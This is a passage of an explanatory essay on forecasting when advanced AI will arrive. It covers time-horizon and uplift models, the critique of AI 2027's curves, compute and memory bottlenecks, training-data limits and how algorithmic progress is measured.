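In August 2026 the group responded by relying less on time horizons and adding methods based on uplift and revenue, with each forecaster choosing how much weight to give each method. Uplift is much closer to its target. Kokotajlo's medians require only 4.25 more doublings, so making each one 8% easier than the last brings AC forward by less than three months. However, nobody knows today's uplift well, as the first table showed. The forecast therefore depends less on the shape of a long curve and more on where a short one starts. This looks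 like an improvement, because companies can measure their present uplift but not a curve's future shape.

Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates for AC and called this "somewhat encouraging". The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent teams, because each forecaster guessed the inputs for all three methods and the methods share the rest of the model.

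Which inputs matter most also depends on the milestone. Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model uses a guess that research taste doubles in value about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *TasteVal* (2026), which compared AI's research taste with that of human experts, measured a doubling every 4.6 points. Replacing the guess with this measurement raised the share of 10,000 simulations with a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88%. In such a singularity, AI has already taken over AI research, and better taste alone is enough to make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Research taste matters much less for AC, which is mainly about coding. *TasteVal* calls the result a naive extrapolation, and the result assumes that a recent rate of improvement will continue far beyond the models tested.

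### titotal's critique and the reply

The AI Futures Project had an earlier warning about superexponential curves. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent, along with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This milestone is similar to AC but somewhat harder. Two months later, the computational physicist titotal criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

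The forecasters had given about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.1, the third 3.6, and so on. On this curve, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

The starting horizon doesn't appear in that sum, so the horizon would reach infinity on the same day even if it started at a nanosecond. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the project's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

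titotal also found that the 10% had no range around it, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. The published spread of dates therefore left out much of the real uncertainty. There was little hope of getting the number from the data either. titotal fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's 11 points, each with three adjustable values, and both fitted about equally well. One had an infinite time horizon by 2030. On the other, the horizon in 2030 was a few months.

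titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data points to trust. Their forecasts for the superhuman coder range from less than a year away to never. titotal didn't endorse any of the curves.

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in their model, one of which had made the median about nine months too early. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic had found moved Eli Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, but rejected the conclusion that the model was bad. They still thought superexponential growth was likely, and said they should have given it more weight.

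They also had a good answer to the nanosecond problem, which is that the difficulty of the next doubling should depend on how capable AI already is, not on the date. An AI with a shorter horizon is further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. On the 10% curve, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

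That fixes the absurd result, but it also links the starting horizon to the first doubling time, so changing only one of them, as the basic method does, produces nonsense. The reply also doesn't help anyone choose between the curves. titotal was right that the data couldn't settle that choice, so the forecast depended heavily on a conceptual argument that reasonable people reject.

They also disagreed about how to use such an uncertain model. titotal advised against basing life decisions on it and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The authors replied that people can't avoid the question, because someone who decides to spend three years at law school is already betting that AI won't make the degree worthless, whether or not they estimate the odds.

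### Models that start from compute or the economy

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* forecasts when *transformative AI*, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive. As language models get more training compute, their writing gets harder to tell apart from a person's, and a published scaling law (a formula relating compute and data to performance) describes how fast. Epoch AI assumes that an AI could do scientific work once a human judge would have to read about as much as a whole scientific paper to notice the difference. The scaling law and this assumption together give the amount of compute needed, and the model forecasts transformative AI for when spending, better chips and better algorithms together supply that amount. The model's median was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084.

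Two of its inputs are hard to measure. One is how much text the judge would need, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments). The other is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. Epoch AI's median for this is 53, with 70% of the probability between about 10 and 290. Both ranges came wholly or partly from polls of Epoch AI's staff. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* varied both inputs and found the predicted date fairly sensitive to each.

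*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran the model with estimates from superforecasters and experts in a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022. Most of the difference in the resulting dates came from two other inputs, the growth of spending and the rate of algorithmic progress, because the forecasters expected much slower growth than Epoch AI did. The inputs that make a team unsure of its own forecast can therefore differ from those that explain why it disagrees with another team.

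Even with those forecasters' inputs, the model produced much earlier dates for transformative AI than the forecasters' own. So they must also have disagreed with the model's structure or thought it left out something important.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates spending within the model, whereas the Direct Approach assumes that spending grows at a chosen rate until it hits a ceiling. In GATE, investment buys compute and research, which allow AI to automate more work. The economy grows, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. GATE can therefore be used to study drivers that the other models leave out, such as investors' uncertainty about returns. An optional part of the model lets investors learn about AI's abilities over time, and Epoch AI expects their uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034.

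GATE makes some strong simplifications to achieve this. It assumes that a planner chooses all investment for the good of consumers, so it leaves out competition between companies.

How much work AI can automate at a given level of capability is important in several of these models. It underlies $1/v$ in Kwa's model and today's uplift in the three-input one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, similarly found that the rate and ceiling of research automation were among the uncertain parameters that dominated the output of the Full Takeoff Model, Tom Davidson's earlier simulation of AI speeding up AI research. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent, because Kwa's is a simplification of the AI Futures Model, which borrows a good deal from Davidson's. Not all of the rankings are thorough,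 either. Epoch AI describes the one in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, its website for exploring Davidson's model, as "superficial".

### How a ranking goes wrong

A sensitivity analysis can make an important input look unimportant if it tests too narrow a range. *AI 2027* used a curve to forecast when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters chose 1.5 as their estimate of what the best human could do, and they assumed that AI's scores would eventually level off at 2.0. They tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the choice made little difference. As titotal pointed out, all those ceilings are above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. The range should include any value that changes the answer in kind, such as from a date to "never", unless the forecaster has a good reason to rule that value out.

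Treating related inputs as independent is usually a subtler error. In the three-input model, today's uplift and the doubling time both rely on Anthropic's staff surveys, so someone who trusts the surveys will choose a higher uplift and a shorter doubling time than someone who doesn't. If the two inputs always move together across the ranges used above, the standard deviation rises from 17 months to about 24. Splitting the variance between them also stops making sense, because learning one would reveal the other.

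AI Futures Project built some of these links into its model, so that AIs that improve quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly at research taste. In the December 2025 results, research after full automation accelerated at least as sharply as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Someone who assumed independence would underestimate how often early automation leads to very fast progress. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the link is right, though. If automation comes late, companies will have built up a huge stock of compute by then, which might make the next stage faster instead.

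The worst mistake is to overlook drivers that the model leaves out or fixes in advance, because the ranking will show them as having no effect. GATE leaves out the availability of data. The AI Futures Model has no separate input for data and assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Kwa's model includes compute and human labour but gives each a single path, so neither can add to the spread of the forecasts, however uncertain their paths are.

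A forecaster can check whether an omission matters without building a bigger model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something outside the three-input model, such as a data shortage or a new law, delays AC by 24 months. This adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 24² = 92 to the model's variance of 294. The possible delay then accounts for 24% of the total variance, more than five times as much as the uplift at AC, which the model does include.

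## Estimate what a slower supply of compute would do

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Forecasts that extrapolate recent AI progress usually assume that similar growth will continue. Companies use compute to train new models, and larger training runs generally produce more capable ones. They also run experiments, most of them much smaller, to test new methods. Finally, they run the finished models for customers and for their own research, and a model often does better on a hard task with more compute.

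A company that runs short of compute can choose which of these to cut. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute, even if the total grew more slowly. They would then run fewer experiments, so better methods would arrive later.

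### A rule linking compute to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a forecasting rule from two of these uses, training and experiments. The paper uses OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate the company's research compute from 2018 to 2025, with some guesswork about which chips it used and what they cost. OpenAI's research compute and METR's time horizons each grew at a roughly constant percentage rate.

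In their model, the time horizon $Y$ depends only on effective compute $AC$, where $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve at the rate

$$\frac{A'}{A} \propto \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is compute for experiments and $\beta$ is again how quickly improvements get harder to find. If $E$ grows steadily, $A'/A$ settles at a constant value. The top and bottom of the fraction must then grow equally fast, so $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of $E$. If training and experimental compute also grow together, the result is

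$$g_Y = k\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

Here each $g$ is a logarithmic growth rate, and $k$ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. If $k$ and $\lambda/\beta$ stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Halving a logarithmic rate means taking the square root of the yearly multiple, so ninefold yearly growth becomes threefold.

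The paper's estimates are about 0.45 for $k$ and 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$. With these values and fourfold growth in compute, the formula gives a time horizon that doubles about every seven months, which is METR's long-run trend.

To check that $k$ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same and only the compute changes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how well each model's size matched its training data. The fit is good, but it covers only two families, the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains level off slightly among the largest models.

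For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by the technology news site The Information. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assumed the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue afterwards. They measured the delays against the old seven-month trend.

| Time horizon | Delay from slower compute growth |
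|---|---|
| One week at 50% success | 2 years |
| One month at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month at 80% success | 7 years |

Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because AI reaches them later, when compute is already growing slowly. If the levelling off among the largest models is real, the delay for a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

### Work out a delay by hand

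Until this autumn, 16 hours was a natural starting point for such a calculation. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks were that long, as The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported. A working month is about 167 hours, the figure in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. Getting from one to the other takes

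$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4 \text{ doublings}$$

At the 2024–25 trend of one doubling every four months, the wait is 14 months. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves at the start of the wait, each doubling takes eight months and the wait is 27 months.

METR has since added longer tasks, as Faisal reported, so November's week-long (40-hour) horizon and 3.6-month doubling time are now a better starting point. A month-long horizon is only 2.1 doublings away. It would arrive in about July 2027 at the current pace, or in February 2028 if compute growth had halved immediately.

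The slowdown may also start later. Suppose a milestone is due at time $T$ on the present trend, but at an earlier time $s$ the growth rate of compute falls to a fraction $r$ of what it was. The remaining progress then takes $1/r$ times as long, so

$$\text{delay} = (T - s)\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)$$

When growth halves, the delay is $T - s$, the time from the slowdown to the original forecast date. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a one-month horizon due in July 2027 isn't delayed. A working year (2,000 hours), due in about July 2028, is delayed by seven months, and a working century, due in July 2030, by two and a half years.

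The paper's projected delays are therefore out of date for the milestones it chose, although the rule behind them may still be right. Counting from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, the seven-month trend would have reached a one-week horizon in about January 2028. Models reached it more than a year earlier, well before the projected slowdown. Anyone applying the rule to another group's forecast should check that the forecast doesn't already include slower compute growth, as Kwa's does from 2029.

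### Does algorithmic progress need more compute?

The rule's weak point is its assumption that only compute for experiments improves algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that included human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth slowed the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, but AI systems that do research could add labour much faster than hiring does. The paper rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware.

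A forecaster can get a lower limit on the delay by assuming the opposite, that algorithms keep improving at the same rate whatever happens to compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate this rate at about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, effective compute growth slows from 14-fold to 7-fold, and the time horizon grows 26% more slowly. The wait from 16 hours to a month is then 18 months, instead of 27 under the earlier assumption. The 3.5-fold estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 2 to 37, but across that range the wait is only 16 to 20 months. So halving compute growth adds between a few months and a little over a year to the original 14 months.

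Recent evidence doesn't fit the strict rule well. The doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, so the time horizon's logarithmic growth rate roughly doubled. Under the rule, compute growth should have risen from fourfold to about 16-fold a year, but OpenAI's total compute didn't grow that fast. One rival explanation is that compute for experiments may have grown faster than the total. Davidson concluded in November 2026 that AI labour had already sped up research about twofold without hitting a compute shortage, which counts against the economists who expected compute to be a strict bottleneck from the start. He had argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that compute might not hold back such an acceleration until its late stages.

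However, a speed-up while compute is growing fourfold a year doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. Davidson still thinks bottlenecks could appear later, and that many improvements may depend on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a reason to take this seriously, because it reports that some algorithms appear only in the largest models, while others appear in small ones too. If a method helps only in a very large training run, researchers may not discover its value until someone can afford the run.

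For a moderate slowdown over the next year or two, the truth is probably between the two assumptions. The strict rule becomes more plausible the longer the slowdown lasts, because researchers run out of methods they can test with the compute they have.

### How reinforcement learning can speed up a trend for a while

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Reinforcement learning used only a small part of training compute until companies began expanding it in 2024 and 2025, and that expansion may have made the recent trend unusually fast.

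Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it. If that share rises to 10% in the first year, the compute used for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold. If the share reaches 50% in the second year, that compute grows another 20-fold. After that the share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning can soon grow no faster than the total. The earlier gains remain, but progress returns to its previous speed.

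*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, the time horizon would be about ten times longer than on the seven-month trend, a gain of two years of progress. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated the gain at about one year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked for a sudden leap from reinforcement learning and found none. Time horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days before that.

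METR's latest doubling time is still 3.6 months, so the return to seven months hasn't happened so far. That is evidence against the simplest version of the story, but another temporary boost may have taken over. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research to compute that was already available. A company can catch up like this only once. Another possible boost is heavier use of compute at run time, which gets expensive if it has to keep growing.

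Whether the boost lasts matters about as much as whether compute growth halves. The table shows how long it takes to get from a one-week horizon in November 2026 to a one-month horizon.

| Underlying trend | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves now |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace lasts (3.6-month doublings) | 7 months | 15 months |
| Boost ends now (7-month doublings) | 14 months | 29 months |

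A forecaster who fits the rule to the fast period and treats the result as the normal effect of compute will predict progress that is too fast in both columns.

### Which limit comes first

Memory is probably the tightest limit on the supply of AI chips now. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and mounted beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025 was in packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Memory became the main shortage during 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027.

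The market research firm TrendForce expects the price of this memory to rise by 122% in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Memory made up about two thirds of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025. If that share is still about right, the price rise alone would increase the component cost by about 80%. Paying more won't produce much extra memory in 2027. Manufacturers had finished much of their negotiation over that year's capacity by August, according to Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*.

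Estimates of when the shortage will end differ by years. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of the memory maker Team Group does not expect supply to meet demand before the second half of 2028, while SK Hynix, one of the three main suppliers, says 2030. Both companies benefit when customers believe they must buy early. The Harvard professor Willy Shih expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and points out that every previous memory boom ended once the new supply arrived.

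A compute shortage slows the leading AI companies less than the whole industry because they can outbid other customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Their growth must eventually fall towards the industry's rate, but the resulting slowdown would be fairly mild. By the proportional rule, going from fourfold to threefold growth would lengthen a 3.6-month doubling time to 4.5 months.

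Advanced processors may be the next bottleneck. The four biggest American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could take more by outbidding phone makers. Their next chips need a newer manufacturing process and will take a larger share. By July 2026, TSMC, which makes most of these processors, was short of both advanced wafers and packaging, as Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported. (A conflict over Taiwan could cut the supply far more abruptly.)

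People disagree most about electricity. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* summarizes the view of the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thinks that processors and memory are the real limits and that power in the United States is easy to expand. Kahn argues in *The Bottleneck You Can't Code Your Way Out Of* that the shortage has already moved from chips to power. He cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that 40% of AI data centres will be short of power by 2027, and developers' reports that up to half of planned projects face delays connecting to the grid. In a teaching model from Stanford, power also falls behind chip production in 2025–26.

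These views conflict less than they seem to. When a grid delay stops one site, the chips can go to another, and the rising price of memory suggests that buyers still have somewhere to install it. But power could easily become the main limit once chip supply improves. Creative Strategies' *Counting Real AI Capacity* warns that announced megawatts can take years to become usable compute, and a finished building full of chips can stand idle because its cooling isn't ready. Forecasters should therefore count working capacity and ignore most announcements.

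Construction time makes all of these limits harder to overcome. Epoch AI estimated that it takes about half a year to buy chips in bulk, one to three years to build a very large data centre, two to three for a large power plant and four to five for a new chip factory. It also estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Investors like to see returns from one step before funding the next, so the delays accumulate, and in its estimate a trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips slips from 2030 to about 2035. Some projects go much faster, such as xAI's first Colossus data centre, which took 122 days. The estimate also assumed that OpenAI's compute spending would grow 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI planned to triple it in 2026, to $50 billion. That budget showed little sign of the predicted slowdown, though it may still come.

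Money is likely to become the main limit at the end of the decade. Epoch AI expected the industry's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and to use up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. Once the leading AI companies can't grow by taking a larger share, spending would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. Even if it only doubled each year, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy dramatically.

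A sensible central estimate is that memory supply will limit the industry through 2027 and that the leading companies' growth will slow noticeably in 2028 or 2029. Until then, those companies can outbid others, so a forecast for 2027 needs only a small adjustment. A forecast for the 2030s depends heavily on what happens after the slowdown.

### What a fall in investment would change

A fall in investment needs its own calculation because it could happen suddenly and at any time. It also affects compute more slowly than people might expect, since existing chips keep working when a company stops buying new ones.

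Suppose the world's AI compute has tripled in the past year, and spending now stays flat while chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, about the historical rate. Ignoring chips that wear out, compute grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. If the leading companies' compute grows at the same pace, then under the proportional rule a 3.6-month doubling time lengthens to 8 months in the first year, 11 in the second and more than 12 in the third. If spending halves instead, compute still grows by 43% in the first year, and the doubling time is about 14 months.

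An individual company's compute could shrink sharply even as the world's total grew. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they might have to use less if they lost their funding. The proportional rule was designed for changes in the growth rate, so it doesn't handle a drop in compute well. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified AI Futures Model to estimate the effect of cutting a company's research compute to a tenth and keeping it there while AI is taking over AI research. It estimates that progress would be about six times slower than if compute had stayed at its previous level, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

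It isn't ten times slower because better algorithms partly make up for missing hardware. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor of $q$, the slowdown in the long run is

$$N = \left(q \times 10^{\beta}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

With $q = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, $N$ is the square root of 40, or 6.3. If improvements barely get harder to find ($\beta$ near zero), the slowdown is only as large as the loss of research effort. If they quickly get much harder to find ($\beta$ very large), algorithms can't compensate and the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten.

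Hiring would probably fall too, so a crash would also remove the small protection that human researchers gave in Whitfill and colleagues' calculation. But failing companies would release chips that others could rent cheaply, and new memory factories might open just as demand fell. A forecaster should therefore model a crash as a separate branch, with its own probability and compute path, and decide whether the company at the frontier would lose access to chips or gain it.

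## Estimate the effect of data limits and missing research breakthroughs

A company with plenty of compute can still run short of training data. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the supply of human-written text grows much more slowly.

### When the text was supposed to run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated when AI training would use up the public text that people have written. A later version, with figures for 2024, started from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about four bytes, which makes some 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Only 10–40% of this text is good enough for training,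 but a model can usefully read the same text several times. These two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest datasets then had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. A fortyfold increase at that pace takes 4.2 years, so the median date for running out of data was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The 95% range for the size of the web is sixteenfold, but datasets were growing so fast that this uncertainty changes the date by only about three years.

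Companies then used text faster than the projection assumed. The projection assumed the balance of model size and data that uses training compute most efficiently, but a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, frontier models are trained on up to 100 times as much text per unit of model size as that balance calls for. At that ratio, the same training compute uses ten times as much text, which would move the projected date from 2028 to about 2026. Many current models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic data powering pretraining*, argues that these models need even more text and that training on the same text more than about twice harms them more than other models.

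So the shortage was probably real, but it didn't stop progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) lists scarce internet text as one reason AI improved less in 2025 than it could have, and credits new techniques such as reinforcement learning with keeping up the overall pace. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of gains came from what the company did after pretraining. In the second half of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues had expected companies to find other data in time, so their 2028 date was not a prediction that progress would stop.

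### What companies train on instead

One substitute is synthetic data, meaning text that AI writes or rewrites. In 2024 the evidence for it was mixed, because models that train repeatedly on their own output produce more uniform and less realistic results. Rewriting human text works better. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports Nvidia's comparison of three web datasets, using models of the same size and the same amount of training. The dataset that included rewritten text scored 60.1 on an average of ten tests, while the others scored 57.0 and 53.2. The 7-point spread was bigger than the gain from the model design change that the paper was about. Rewriting probably helps because a model learns a fact better after seeing it in several forms.

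Simple rephrasing eventually stops helping. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found lower error and less sign of a plateau with "megadocs", a different kind of synthetic document. The paper converts such gains into amounts of ordinary text, using a scaling law for the model's prediction error (its *loss*):

$$\text{loss} = 1.89 + \frac{1.30}{D^{0.23}}$$

$D$ is the amount of data, and 1.89 is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Reducing the rest of the loss by 10% takes 58% more data, so a synthetic method that achieves the same reduction is equivalent to having 58% more text. Forecasters can use this equivalence to include synthetic data in an estimate of the stock of text.

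Companies also buy data from experts. Paying for rare skills makes more sense than paying people to write ordinary text, which would be impractically expensive: Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and firms such as Mechanize turn real software into practice tasks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars.

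Forethought points out that this approach is limited because filtering the web and hiring specialists both extract skill that people already have. Once the data is as good as the best experts can make it, AI has to produce anything better itself, by thinking for longer or practising on harder problems. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, but says the effect may be small, since companies have been getting close to the limit in many fields without an obvious slowdown.

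### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score each attempt. Computers can test programs and check formal proofs, so companies can create almost unlimited practice tasks in programming and mathematics. Nobody has an equally easy way to score a business strategy or the choice of a research question.

The difference was clear in early 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) looked at software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It estimated that, as of March, AI's 50% time horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years, about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be only four times longer.

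When a task is easy to check, the company has a score to train the AI on, and the finished AI can write its own tests and keep fixing its work until they pass, so its mistakes matter less. In the author's own trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two huge software projects, but only a few days to a little over a week of work on a difficult AI research task. These were one person's informal trials, but the difference is large. The research task was easy to check too, so the AI struggled with it mostly because it was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

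Redwood Research thinks the time horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. That makes the total gap between easily checked software and ordinary company work about fiftyfold, or 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, ordinary work is 20 months behind. If the horizon for ordinary work doubles only half as fast, the gap is 40 months and growing. Redwood Research did think that judgement was improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out long tasks.

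*TasteVal* later found that research taste was improving faster than AI Futures Project had guessed, which is evidence against a lasting gap. But such a comparison needs tasks with measurable results. Some kinds of judgement are hard both to train and to measure because there is no good way to check them, so forecasters know least about the skills most likely to hold AI back. The fast trend in checkable software is much more useful for forecasting an Automated Coder than a Superhuman AI Researcher, because most AI research involves expensive experiments or results that take judgement to interpret.

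### Why models hide data inside algorithmic progress

Most timeline models, including the AI Futures Model, have no separate input for data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual approach, which equates AI capability with effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithm quality, $A$. Nobody observes $A$ directly, so researchers calculate it as the improvement that compute doesn't explain, just as economists measure technological progress as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. Better data improves a model without using more compute, so it ends up in $A$ along with better algorithms. Researchers can therefore use this approach without knowing what companies train on, which companies rarely publish.

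Beren argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of this improvement, while noting that algorithms had begun to contribute more. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. They took a published model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using different combinations of design and dataset, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both reduced it only about 15-fold, so the gains don't multiply.

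A model that includes only the total growth of $A$ can't show how much progress would slow if data stopped improving. Suppose effective compute grows 12-fold a year, fourfold from compute and threefold from $A$, and two thirds of $A$'s logarithmic growth comes from data. If the data stops improving, $A$ grows only 1.44-fold a year and effective compute 5.8-fold. Under the rule that ties time horizons to effective compute, the doubling time of time horizons then lengthens from 3.6 months to 5.1 months.

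Data also has its own limits. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selections from the same crawl of the web. There is only so much to gain from selecting better, and hiring more researchers doesn't make the web larger. But Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that AI researchers could automate much of the work of improving datasets, by training on different selections and seeing what works. If so, counting data improvements as algorithmic progress is less of a mistake than it looks.

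The two-thirds share is also uncertain for frontier models. Mediocre text uses up the limited capacity of small models, but large models may have enough capacity to spare. And some of the most valuable research on model design made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment on small models can't detect.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

The simplest method is to find two models with the same ability and compare their training compute. If the newer one came out $t$ years later, then

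$$\text{yearly gain} = \left(\frac{\text{compute of the older model}}{\text{compute of the newer model}}\right)^{1/t}$$

A model that matches one from two years earlier with a ninth of the training compute implies that compute efficiency tripled each year. This method can go badly wrong with few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year.

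Researchers can instead fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. This makes the result less sensitive to unusual pairs but requires stronger assumptions. One influential estimate of threefold growth a year, with a 95% range from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, was based on the assumption that every company's algorithms were equally good at any given date. They weren't, and correcting for this might make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

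Other estimates run as high as 20-fold a year. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who worked on several of them, has a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Many mostly miss improvements made after pretraining, for which companies publish little data. Some count a small model as efficient but leave out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example of such a small model, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute.

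Agreement between estimates can mislead too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, all roughly three- or fourfold a year. One measures training compute, another uses the prices of open models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The first two may not be comparable, because the efficiency of running a model needn't improve at the same rate as the efficiency of training it.

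*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating with no extra compute or people. Research kept accelerating in 49% of simulations. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether this happens, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. Research kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

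### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

All these estimates usually assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers what happens if it doesn't. Write a model's capability as

$$k \log F + b$$

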